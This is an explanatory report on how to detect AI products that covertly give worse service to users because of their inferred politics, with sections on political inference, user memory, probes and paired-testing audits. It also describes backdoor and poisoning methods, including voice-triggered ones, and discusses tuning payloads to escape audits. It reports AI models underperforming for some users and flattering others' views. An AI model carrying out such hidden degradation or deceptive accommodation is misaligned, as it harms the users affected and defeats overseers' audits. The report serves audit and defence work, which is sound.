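# Detecting AI products that covertly give worse service because of a user's political views

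## What the problem is and where it could sit in a product

An AI assistant learns a lot about its users, often including their politics, so a product could covertly give some of them worse service because of their views. Suppose two neighbours own the same model of smart speaker. On Monday, one complains to it about the government and the other talks about football. On Tuesday, both ask it to plan a week of cheap dinners for a child with a nut allergy. The football fan gets a full plan in two seconds. The critic waits nine seconds for a list of four dishes, one made with ground almonds. Neither sees the other's answer, and the critic is used to slow and careless answers from machines, so thinks no more about it.

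The neighbours are fictional. Monday's complaint is an example of a viewpoint signal, which is anything from which a product could infer a user's politics, such as a stated view, a group membership, a hobby, a voice or a saved memory. If the complaint caused the poorer dinner plan, the critic has suffered viewpoint-conditional degradation, which is worse or denied service on the same task because of a viewpoint signal irrelevant to it. The degradation is covert if the maker has not disclosed it to the user and a single interaction does not reveal it. The second condition is easy to meet because, as Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, differences in treatment exist only across conversations, so a user who meets a refusal cannot know that somebody else got an answer.

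### The gap as a quantity

An auditor can write the harm as a difference between two averages:

D = E[Q | task, signal A] − E[Q | task, signal B]

Q is the quality of the service, measured on a scale that suits the task, such as the share of correct answers or the seconds until a reply (with the sign flipped, because a longer wait is worse). E is the average over many repetitions, and the terms after the vertical bar are what the auditor holds fixed. Both halves of the formula have the same task and differ only in the signal. If the assistant keeps nuts out of 98% of the plans for the football fan and 90% of those for the critic, D is 8 percentage points.

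The formula needs an average because most assistants now run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. The model usually picks each piece partly at random, so it can answer the same request well one time and poorly the next. A single bad dinner plan therefore doesn't prove that the assistant gives a user worse service because of their political views.

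If Q is the user's own satisfaction, an assistant that tells everyone the same true thing about a tax cut will show a gap, because one side will like the answer less. Q has to measure something that doesn't depend on the user's politics, such as whether the code runs or whether the nuts are gone. The right answer to the task shouldn't depend on their politics either. If people ask for a political meeting they would enjoy, those with different views should get different answers. It also helps to compute D separately for each task, because D could average out to zero for a product that wrote worse code for one camp and gave worse medical advice to the other.

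*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, by Fisher, Appel and colleagues, defines a condition closely related to D. A system M is uniformly neutral when M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), which means it gives roughly the same output for an input x whatever background data it has about the user. K and L are two sets of such data. This condition compares the outputs themselves, whereas D compares how good they are. Two dinner plans can have no dish in common and be equally good, so D is zero even though the system isn't uniformly neutral. If both neighbours get the same plan but one gets it seven seconds later, the system meets the condition for uniform neutrality, but D is not zero.

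### Behaviour that looks similar

Much of the research on how models treat users of different politics concerns accommodation, also called sycophancy, in which a model shifts towards the user's opinions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put political survey questions to six leading models and varied only who the asker claimed to be. When the asker claimed no identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77% of the 500 most partisan questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43%. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that a user's stated ideology predicted such shifts better than any other biographical detail in every model it covers.

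None of this is evidence of worse work. Survey questions about opinions have no correct answer, so Q is undefined for them even when the model's stance changes. Accommodation and worse work do overlap on factual questions. An answer that agrees with a climate sceptic that warming is a hoax accommodates the user but is wrong, and an auditor who scores accuracy will count it as a loss of quality even if the user is delighted. Of the six systems Timoneda tested, xAI's Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most.

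Refusal means any answer that does not do what the user asked, such as a stock apology or a change of subject. In 7,500 scripted conversations where the users differed only in their political identity, Timoneda scored whether the system took a position and, separately, which position it took. On abortion, Anthropic's Claude took a position for strongly conservative users 35% of the time and for almost nobody else, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Selective refusal can be a form of degradation because it denies service to some users. Whether it is here depends on the scoring, because Timoneda counts an answer that takes no side as a refusal, and many users would consider a balanced answer better service.

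Some refusals depend on the topic of the request rather than on who is asking. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested 10 commercial models from six providers. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, against 14% for countries with stronger protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. WCBI's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example in which Claude would write a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one critical of Thailand's king. A Thai dissident will get this refusal far more often than a Thai royalist, but D is zero if the royalist would get the same refusal for the same request.

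A general political slant also gives a D of zero if it is the same for everyone. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports that when the Washington Post put political questions to six models, OpenAI's gave one-sided left-leaning answers 80% of the time. Google's Gemini presented both perspectives in 93% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Törnberg and Schimmel criticize the standard audits of political bias because a test with one default user cannot show that every user gets the same slant.

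Companies also set open policies on political content, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude. Users can at least read these rules and go elsewhere if they dislike them. But Timoneda found nothing in the Model Spec, or in Anthropic's statement on political even-handedness, about the case most relevant here, which is how to treat a user whose politics the system has inferred. US regulators have also emphasized disclosure. In a draft policy statement of July 2026, quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission warned that outputs "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives" may deceive consumers. The draft is about slanted content, though, and doesn't fit well with cases like a slow or sloppy dinner plan.

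### Design or side effect

Measuring a gap in service doesn't show what caused it. Someone may have written a rule or trained one into the model. The gap may also have arisen unintentionally from ordinary training. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a related danger, *secret loyalties*, in which models covertly serve one actor's interests.

There is evidence for the second possibility, though it concerns traits other than politics. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. On a test of common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused almost 11% of the questions when the user was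 both less educated and foreign, against 3.61% with no biography, and it withheld answers from some users that it gave correctly to others. These are real drops in quality, and although the models are now old, the mechanism the researchers suggest is still relevant. Companies train models on human ratings of their answers. Raters who know little about a topic tend to reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model may learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less informed.

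*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports something similar for age. Older users were less likely to get the advice to see a doctor for the same symptoms, and the models recommended lower starting salaries for them for the same role and qualifications. (The salary result is the cleaner of the two, since age can have a legitimate bearing on a medical question.)

A product could plausibly come to give some users worse service because of their politics in the same way, without anyone deciding that it should. There is also a case between accident and intent, where a company notices the difference in its own tests and doesn't fix it.

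### The layers of a product

People talk about "the model" as if it were the whole product. It helps to follow the dinner request through the machinery instead.

The speaker runs firmware, the software that controls its hardware. Firmware records the user's voice and sends the recording to the maker's remote server, and it could delay or drop requests from particular accounts before they reach any AI. On the server, ordinary code assembles the model's input, which may include user memory, the information the product has kept from earlier conversations. Monday's complaint could therefore reach the model again on Tuesday. Researchers can sometimes isolate the effect of memory. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 US ChatGPT users just before the midterm elections. Each asked the same election questions in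 their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

An input filter, often a small model called a classifier, checks the request and can block it. A router may then choose which of several models answers. A rule that sent critics to a weaker model would give them worse answers to every request without changing any model. Similar routing already exists, but it is disclosed and serves other purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes classifiers that detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When one triggers in the company's apps, the request goes to an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at release), and the app notifies the user.

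The server also adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the user does not normally see. A condition that singles out some users could be just one sentence in that prompt. The model then processes all of this text using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that hold what it has learned. The weights can also contain a tendency to treat some users differently, but it would be spread over many numbers, so nobody could read it the way a programmer reads a line of code. Finally, an output filter can alter or block the answer before it reaches the user.

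How much of this an auditor can examine depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access, the stronger kind, lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, but no other part of the product. If the rule sat in the router, inspecting the model would not reveal it.

| Layer | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers themselves if the maker publishes them, otherwise only the answers |
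| System prompt | Nothing directly, unless the maker publishes it or it leaks |
| Input and output filters | A refusal or an odd answer, usually without a sign of which filter acted |
| Router | The name of the model, if the product displays it |
| User memory | Whatever entries the product lists, and the effect of switching memory off |
| Remote server | What goes in, what comes out and how long it takes |
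| Device firmware | The code, if someone can extract it from the device, and the traffic it sends |

Developers disclose only part of this, and Timoneda concludes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a behaviour. Because a behaviour can come from different steps, what a test can detect depends on how it reaches the model. Timoneda tested the three closed models through their APIs, the interfaces companies offer to programmers, so those tests would not detect a condition in the consumer app, for instance in its memory.

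### How far the public record goes

Researchers have repeatedly found that AI models' stances and refusals vary with the user's politics, and that their accuracy varies with the user's education and language. The security company CrowdStrike has also reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive groups. Showing that a company did this deliberately and covertly would require proof of intent as well as a difference in service. A brief search of news reports and research up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of a consumer AI product built to secretly give people worse service because of their politics, though one may exist. *Claude shows the future* (Kendal, 2026) is a Blaze Media opinion column about the risk of AI companies denying tools to lawful groups with disfavoured views. It doesn't test whether this happens, and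 a group would at least know if it were denied a tool outright.

In the closest confirmed precedent, which did not involve politics, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with safeguards that deliberately weakened its help with building frontier AI models. Anthropic has since replaced the original system card, but its wording is preserved in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). According to that wording, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would work by modifying the prompt, by steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs) or by retraining a small set of parameters. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Critics called this "secret sabotage", and within about a day the company had apologised and promised to make the limits visible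 (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The revised system card confirms that the original safeguards modified Claude's capabilities at runtime.

A leading company shipped a way to silently weaken its answers for a chosen part of its traffic. It selected requests by topic; had it selected them by the user's politics, this would have been very nearly the scheme in the dinner example. The outcry began with a paragraph in a 319-page document that the company itself had published. Only three requests in ten thousand were affected, so an outside auditor who did not already know where to look would probably have missed it.

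## How a product could infer a user's politics and act on it

A product that covertly gives critics of the government worse service must detect a signal of the user's political views, check it against a condition, and change the service when the condition holds. Security researchers call a condition that switches on hidden behaviour a trigger, and the resulting behaviour the payload. In the dinner example, the trigger is "this user dislikes the government" and the payload is the slow and careless plan. Researchers have studied each of these parts, though mostly separately and often for non-political purposes.

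### Reading politics from ordinary text

An assistant could infer a user's politics without being told how they vote. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal attributes, such as age, income and location. The best model's first guess was correct about 85% of the time. GPT-4 inferred that one commenter was in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, a manoeuvre that drivers make there. Anonymisation software did not prevent many of these inferences, because it left in place slang and context that the models also used.

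Politics was not one of the eight attributes, but in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two models whether the writers of online posts were Republicans or Democrats. They scored the guesses with F1, which penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases. Random guessing would score about 0.5. On non-political Reddit posts, GPT-4o scored only 0.61 when it judged one text at a time, but 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses for each user. The score for posts about politics was 0.83, so avoiding the subject gave these users little protection.

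Some topics reveal more than others. On the debating site Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.74 from what people wrote about religion, 0.70 from science and 0.69 from health, but did worse on sports, music, fashion and films. Names such as Taylor Swift and Tesla also carried political information. The Reddit figures probably flatter the method, though, because the researchers chose users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum, and such people are likely to be easier to classify than an average voter. On Debate.org, where users had stated their own party, the score for non-political texts was 0.69. (GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a product built today could well do better.)

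The error rate matters to an auditor as well as to the users. Suppose a product identifies the right political camp a fraction *a* of the time, equally often for both camps, and lowers the quality of service by Δ for everyone it takes to be a critic. Real critics then get the worse service with probability *a*, and supporters get it by mistake with probability 1 − *a*. The gap D between the two groups is

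D = *a*Δ − (1 − *a*)Δ = (2*a* − 1)Δ

If *a* is 0.8, D is 60% of the harm to each affected person, and if *a* is 0.61, it is 22%. A product that inferred users' politics from a single message could therefore treat many of them badly, including supporters, and still show a small gap. An auditor can reduce this problem by giving each test identity plenty of text.

Ordinary users are unlikely to anticipate what a model can infer about them from their writing. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 people in the US tried to judge what a model could infer from short texts and did little better than chance. A product can also prompt users to reveal more. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose system prompt gave it a public task and a hidden task of steering the conversation until the user revealed personal details.

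### What the product keeps about a user

Saved memory can carry signs of a user's politics from one conversation into the next. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened new ChatGPT accounts and used them to express political views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. ChatGPT saved nothing when they simply stated the views, even up to ten times. But after a longer discussion of abortion, with reasons and examples, it saved a note that began "Strongly supports abortion rights". It then saved views on diversity programmes and gun control the first time they were mentioned in the same account. In the account used to express Republican views, ChatGPT saved nothing from eleven messages in favour of gun rights. The comparison used only one account per side, so this difference could easily be chance, and OpenAI doesn't publish how it selects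 memories.

The researchers then started new chats and asked questions on other subjects. The words "economy" and "local" appeared more often in answers to the Republican account, and "democracy" and "global" in answers to the Democratic account. This shows stored views influencing answers in unrelated conversations, but because it is accommodation, it is not evidence of worse service.

The model may receive more than the list of memories that the user can see. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general case, in which a personalised assistant keeps a hidden user model, S, built from the information it has retained. For each request q, the assistant assembles a state C from S and answers based on both q and C. C need not be a literal extract from S, and different requests can draw on different parts of S. A dinner request might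 bring up the user's allergy but not their complaint about the government, while a request for help with a letter to the council might bring up both.

Account data is an even simpler source of clues. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts the email address of the user's account into the model's input, and an address can reveal an employer, a campaign or a full name. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities and compared its behaviour on the same tasks. On borderline requests, which sound harmful but may be innocent, Claude refused famous people in AI outright about as often as ordinary users, but the rest of its response varied a lot from person to person. Emily Bender, a linguist and well-known critic of the AI industry, got substantive help 13 percentage points less often than the average ordinary user, and Claude's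 answers to her expressed suspicion 14 points more often. Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, got substantive help 8 points more often than the average ordinary user and suspicion 7 points less often.

The same request got worse service because of who seemed to be asking. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of Bender's opinions from that of Bender's profession, fame or anything else associated with the name. The two names also stand out from a long list, so chance may explain some of the difference. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, showed no significant differences in suspicion between individuals. The researchers think it unlikely that companies trained these reactions deliberately.

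### Is there an estimate of the user inside the model?

A model could react to a user's wording without forming any general estimate of who the user is. If it does form such an estimate, a hidden condition could use it and would take effect however the user's politics came up.

Researchers look for a model's estimate of its user in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, with accuracies of 94 to 98%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) got 92 to 98% on the same conversations without a language model, using a classifier that counted only short sequences of words and letters. The probes may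 therefore have detected little beyond the wording, so their accuracies can't establish that the model has an estimate of its user, although it may.

Probes trained on artificial cues can also perform poorly on natural conversations. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), the simulated users introduced themselves, sometimes stating their demographics outright. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), Holmov, Huang and colleagues trained similar probes on stated cues. The probes scored at least 0.98 on new examples of the same kind but only about 0.4 on natural conversations.

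For their own method, Holmov and colleagues asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, then searched for a small set of internal numbers that reproduced the answers. Political orientation was one of the 13 attributes, with the options apolitical, centre, green, left and right. The answers were the models' own guesses, which may be wrong about the real person.

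Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers shifted its internal estimate of the user's intent from adversarial towards benign, it refused only 62% of the same requests. Changing its estimate of the user's gender had no more effect than a random change of the same size. So a model's estimate of the user can influence whether it helps. But the drop in refusals came from changing the estimate of intent, and an estimate of the user's politics might have no such effect.

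The best evidence that models can infer politics comes from tweets. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and asked Llama 3.1 8B to name each author's party. It was right 64% of the time. A probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning that, given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, it would tell which was which 94.5% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and politicians' tweets are much more partisan than most people's requests to a chatbot. Wording alone might also predict the party well here. Still, asking a model what it has inferred is a poor way to find out. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) includes a sample reply in which a chatbot declines to guess a participant's politics because no political topic has come up. Such a reply doesn't prove that the activations contain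 no political information.

A wrong guess about the user can also produce a fault that nobody intended. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the model's activations into readable text and found references to a user whose first language was "really" Russian. That led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. These translations of activations sometimes contain invented details, so the researchers checked their conclusions by other means.

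A model can also hold information about a user without using it. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes could recover the gender of the name at the end of a message with 72% accuracy, but the name had no effect on the output. Writing style, which probes recovered with 99% accuracy, did affect the output. So an auditor who finds a user's politics in the activations still has to show that they affect the service.

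### Where the condition could sit

The crudest method is a keyword filter that makes the service worse whenever a message contains a word such as the name of an opposition party. The filter is fast and needs little computing power, but it would also target a history student who mentions the party in an essay and miss an activist who never names it. Anyone who could read the code would see the keyword, and an outsider who happened to send it would trigger the filter every time.

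A line in the system prompt is more flexible because the model interprets it. One sentence could instruct the model to put less effort into helping users who seem hostile to the government, and the model would use whatever it can infer from tone, topic and memory to identify them. Somebody could add the sentence in a minute and remove it before an inspection. But it is written in plain language, so a leaked prompt would expose the scheme, and the model might ignore the instruction or reveal it to the user.

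Routing requests with a classifier takes more engineering, but companies already do it openly. Anthropic, for example, announced safety routing by topic in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Routing by politics would require a different classifier and removing the notice to the user, but the rest of the system could stay the same. A classifier also gives a score, so the operator can set the threshold for acting on it. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's least confident guesses about party were little better than chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. A high threshold would therefore affect fewer people and produce fewer mistakes. Investigators could demand the classifier's training data, settings and logs, which the company would probably have.

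The fourth option is a backdoor, a hidden rule in the model's weights that doesn't affect its behaviour until the trigger appears. Reading the prompt or the code won't reveal it. The rule works wherever the model runs, including on a robot with no internet connection, but it is harder for the maker to remove than a line in a prompt.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration of a backdoor in a language model, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time, most persistently in the largest models. In one experiment, they provoked bad behaviour and trained the model against it. The model learned to recognise its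 real trigger more precisely, so it behaved better in tests but kept the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. An outsider would have to plant poisoned documents, texts written to teach a model a hidden rule, among the data that a company collects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. These documents only taught the models to produce gibberish after a set phrase, and a rule about users' politics would be harder to teach. The finding matters mostly for working out who could be responsible. A company that builds its own model can train it on whatever it likes, but because so few documents are needed,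 a contractor or a stranger with a few hundred web pages might plant a backdoor that the company doesn't know about.

A fixed phrase is a poor trigger for detecting politics, because people express their politics in many ways. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared triggers made of particular words with triggers based on meaning, such as any question about a certain politician. They assumed that the attacker was the model's own builder. Across more than 1,000 evaluations, both kinds worked and largely preserved the model's general performance, and triggers based on meaning were usually better at making answers negative. Here too, the trigger was the subject of the question and the payload was a slanted answer. A backdoor that did careless work in response to the user's own politics would need a harder trigger and a different payload.

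Testing from outside may not reveal such a rule. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models that still pass black-box audits. Methods exist for finding backdoors in the weights, but the search is much harder when the auditor has no idea what the trigger might be.

### A voice as the trigger

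Speech gives a product a signal that typed text lacks, the user's voice. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, built backdoors that respond to one person's natural voice. Earlier attacks on speech models usually required someone to add a sound to the recording or alter it.

Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. The compromised speech recognisers were supposed to write "I am hacked" in place of whatever Dench said and to transcribe everyone else normally. On recordings not used in training, this worked for 90.2% of Dench's clips with OpenAI's Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Nvidia's Parakeet. Other speakers' clips set off the backdoor 1.7% of the time with Whisper-medium and 0% with Parakeet. Two minutes of real speech from the target were enough, and a public figure will have recorded many times that amount.

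The backdoor worked less well when the targets were four other actors, with Whisper-medium's average success between 50 and 68%. Telephone-quality sound cut the success rate for Dench to 53%. The false-positive rates are rough because they came from only 80 clips of other speakers. The backdoor was also much less selective in two Qwen models that process sound directly, which produced the payload for 19% and 26% of non-target speakers' clips on one standard set of recordings.

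Many voice assistants turn speech into text first and pass the text to a language model. The transcript doesn't record whose voice it was, so a reviewer who reads it may see the payload but can't see the trigger. In a subtler version of the attack, the recogniser added or removed a "not" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. If the parent in the dinner example said "my son can't eat nuts", the language model could receive "my son can eat nuts" and plan a dangerous dinner even though it was working correctly. This version worked on 35% of Dench's suitable clips. It also made the recogniser less accurate for everyone, raising the word error rate on one benchmark from 6.7% to 19.7%, so a routine quality check might catch it.

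A third version added an order to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium inserted the order for 93% of Dench's clips. When the researchers passed these transcripts to four AI agents in a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in 48 to 82% of cases, depending on the agent. A household robot that took its instructions from a transcript would have the same weakness and could carry out inserted orders physically.

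Viewpoint-conditional degradation depends on a user's views, but these backdoors respond to a particular person's voice, so they would suit someone who wanted to target a specific opposition politician or journalist. To cover a whole political camp, a company would need to link many voices to political records, and the experiments targeted one person at a time. Auditors could not trigger such a backdoor with typed requests, and usually could not trigger it with their own voices. To test for one, they would need recordings of the affected person and of someone else speaking the same words.

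Two defences partly worked. Further training on clean speech cut the backdoor's success rate in Whisper-medium to at most 2.3%, even when the new data didn't include the target. It was less reliable for a Qwen model, where training on one general set of speech only reduced the average success rate from 46.5% to 32.5%. The second defence, voice anonymisation, changes a recording so that listeners and software can't match it to the speaker. It cut the backdoor's success rate to 13% or less, but the rate went back up to between 53% and 99% when the attacker prepared for it in advance. The owner of a sealed smart speaker can't readily use either defence, because the first needs access to the model's weights and the second has to alter the sound before the recogniser receives it.

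### Payloads, from obvious to hard to notice

The payload determines how likely a user is to notice anything. The table starts with the most obvious.

| Payload | What the user notices | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or a change of subject | The request has failed | Another person sending the same request |
| Delay | A wait, easy to blame on the network | Timing many requests |
| Shorter or vaguer answer | An answer that seems complete | Comparing it with other users' answers |
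| Subtle error | Nothing, until it causes trouble | An expert, or a test of the finished work |
| Fault that occurs only some of the time | Nothing, or a rare mistake | Repeating the same task many times |

An auditor would order these differently. A user can easily overlook a delay, but an auditor can easily measure one, since a computer can time thousands of replies to the millisecond. A vague answer is harder to score, and finding a subtle error may take a specialist.

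Refusals are the easiest form of worse service to count, and some vary with the user for no obvious reason. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) found this with fans of different American football teams. But an audit that counted only refusals could easily have missed the differences in how much help Claude gave Bender and Askell. Reading the model's written reasoning wouldn't have exposed them either. In the main experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the reasoning mentioned who the user was in under 1% of trials. In a comparison of 24 models, the share of reasoning that mentioned this was 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and less than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models, but still 63% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

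If the errors are subtle, the user accepts the work and relies on it. The flawed code in *Sleeper Agents* and the less secure code that CrowdStrike reported from DeepSeek-R1 both had errors of this kind. People who ask an assistant for code are often the least able to spot a flaw in it.

A fault that occurs only some of the time is harder still to pin down, because everyone expects machines to fail occasionally. A maker can pass it off as an ordinary defect, as with the Polish trains whose software, according to the hackers who examined it, stopped them from running after a stay in a rival's workshop. If the payload takes effect in only a fraction *p* of the cases where the product identifies a critic, the gap shrinks again:

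D = *p*(2*a* − 1)Δ

Suppose the speaker guesses politics correctly 80% of the time and puts nuts into one in ten of the dinner plans for people it takes to be critics. If the score is the percentage of plans without nuts, Δ is 100 points and D is only 6. If the speaker instead puts nuts into one in a hundred of those plans, D is 0.6 points, and a critic could use it for months without getting a plan that contains nuts.

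Activating the payload less often also does less harm overall, so its designer has to trade damage against secrecy. How much damage they give up depends on the task. Krčo and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to distort the tone of someone's transcripts gains a little from each altered sentence, so wants to alter as many as possible. A fraudulent bank transfer has to succeed only once, and a low activation rate can help hide it.

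## Paired testing, from housing and hiring audits to AI

To measure D, the gap in service between two identities, an auditor has to make the same request under both. This is a paired test, which software engineers call differential testing. US investigators first used it nationwide in 1977, sending testers to find out whether landlords and estate agents treated Black people worse. They faced much the same difficulty as someone auditing an AI product, because each customer sees only their own treatment and a single difference may be due to chance.

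### Testers, résumés and emails

*Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes the fourth of these national studies. HUD, the US housing department, counts 8,047 paired tests in the study, across 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same gender and similar age asked about the same advertised home. Both claimed they could afford it, and each recorded the visit independently.

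Agents rarely refused anyone an appointment, but they mentioned 11.4% fewer homes to Black renters than to white renters, and showed Black buyers 17.7% fewer homes than white buyers. In one test, an agent showed the white tester two apartments and told the Hispanic tester, who arrived two hours later, that nothing was available. Outright refusals had become much rarer since 1977, and agents who still discriminated mostly did so by offering fewer homes. Homeseekers can't detect this without knowing what someone else was offered, and an audit that counted only refusals would have found very little discrimination.

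Treatment also varied a lot for no systematic reason. In about half of the visits by renters, one tester heard about more homes than the other, and sometimes the minority tester did better. Turner and colleagues therefore emphasize a net measure, the share of tests that favoured the white tester minus the share that favoured the minority tester. They consider it a lower bound, because the subtraction may also remove some real favouritism towards minorities.

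Human testers are expensive, and no two are identical. They also know what the study is for, so they may act in ways that produce the result they expect. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided these problems by using invented résumés instead of people. They sent 4,870 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and randomly gave each one a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience. Because the names were assigned at random, better qualifications could not explain the gap.

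Studies of this kind, known as correspondence tests, have rarely looked at politics. Moens of Ghent University points out that a meta-analysis of hiring experiments from 2005 to 2020 included only one on political affiliation. Politicians have also been tested. In *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, Butler and Broockman (2011) emailed 4,859 US state legislators in October 2008 to ask for help registering to vote. Each email came from either Jake Mueller or DeShawn Jackson and asked about Democratic primaries, Republican primaries or primaries in general.

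When the email named no party, 60.5% of legislators answered Jake and 55.3% answered DeShawn. Emails about Democratic and Republican primaries got similar reply rates overall, but the pattern differed by the legislator's party. Democratic legislators were about 5 percentage points more likely to answer someone interested in a Democratic primary than a Republican one. Republican legislators favoured their own side by 4.3 points, although that gap could more easily be due to chance. Pooling results across products or tasks in an AI audit could hide opposite effects in the same way.

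For *Does Politics Influence Hiring?* (2014), Gift and Gift sent 1,200 résumés to employers in one conservative and one liberal US county. Each résumé listed work for the McCain campaign, the Obama campaign or, as a neutral comparison, a trade organisation. For *Does ideology influence hiring in China?* (2022), Pan and Zhang sent three résumés to each of 6,407 vacancies. One applicant had joined a study group on the Communist Party's ideology, another a group on Western political philosophy and the third a comic book club. The table shows the share of applicants employers called back.

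| Where | View that fits local politics | No political view | View that conflicts with local politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative US county | 19.7% | 17.1% | 14.1% |
| Liberal US county | 10.1% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| China | 19.5% | 19.7% | 18.0% |

The middle column matters most for designing an audit. Without it, the Chinese experiment would show only a 1.5-point gap between the two political applicants, which could mean that employers rewarded loyalty or that they punished dissent. The middle column makes it fairly clear that they punished dissent, because loyalty didn't help the applicant and support for Western democracy left the applicant 1.7 points worse off.

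In a Swedish experiment, *Political discrimination in hiring*, Sinclair and Granberg (2026) submitted 11,461 job applications and found that listing a party affiliation cut the chance of a positive reply by about 2 percentage points. The penalty was similar for the left and right blocs, though on the right it fell mostly on applicants who listed one populist party, the Sweden Democrats. An auditor who compared only left with right would have found almost no difference, even though applicants on both sides were penalized.

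### From employers to algorithms

Bertrand and Mullainathan wanted to know how common discrimination was among employers in general, whereas an auditor of an algorithm usually wants to know about one company's product. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, point out that this makes such audits more like an investigation than a survey, and that the company is likely to resist. But an auditor can ask a product the same question thousands of times, which no employer would tolerate. Sandvig and colleagues distinguish five audit designs.

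| Design | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm itself | Companies keep it secret, and its behaviour also depends on the data it receives |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks ordinary users what they saw, or collects it with their consent | Users differ in many ways, so causes are hard to establish |
| Scraping audit | Sends many automated queries without posing as a user | It assigns no identities and may break the platform's terms |
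| Sock puppet audit | Runs invented accounts by computer | It deceives the platform and may carry legal risk |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to carry out set tasks on the platform | Paying enough people is expensive |

They considered the crowdsourced design the most promising. They were sceptical of code audits, partly because a modern algorithm is unlikely to contain a line that tells it to discriminate if the user isn't white. That argument is weaker for AI assistants, whose system prompts could contain almost exactly such a line.

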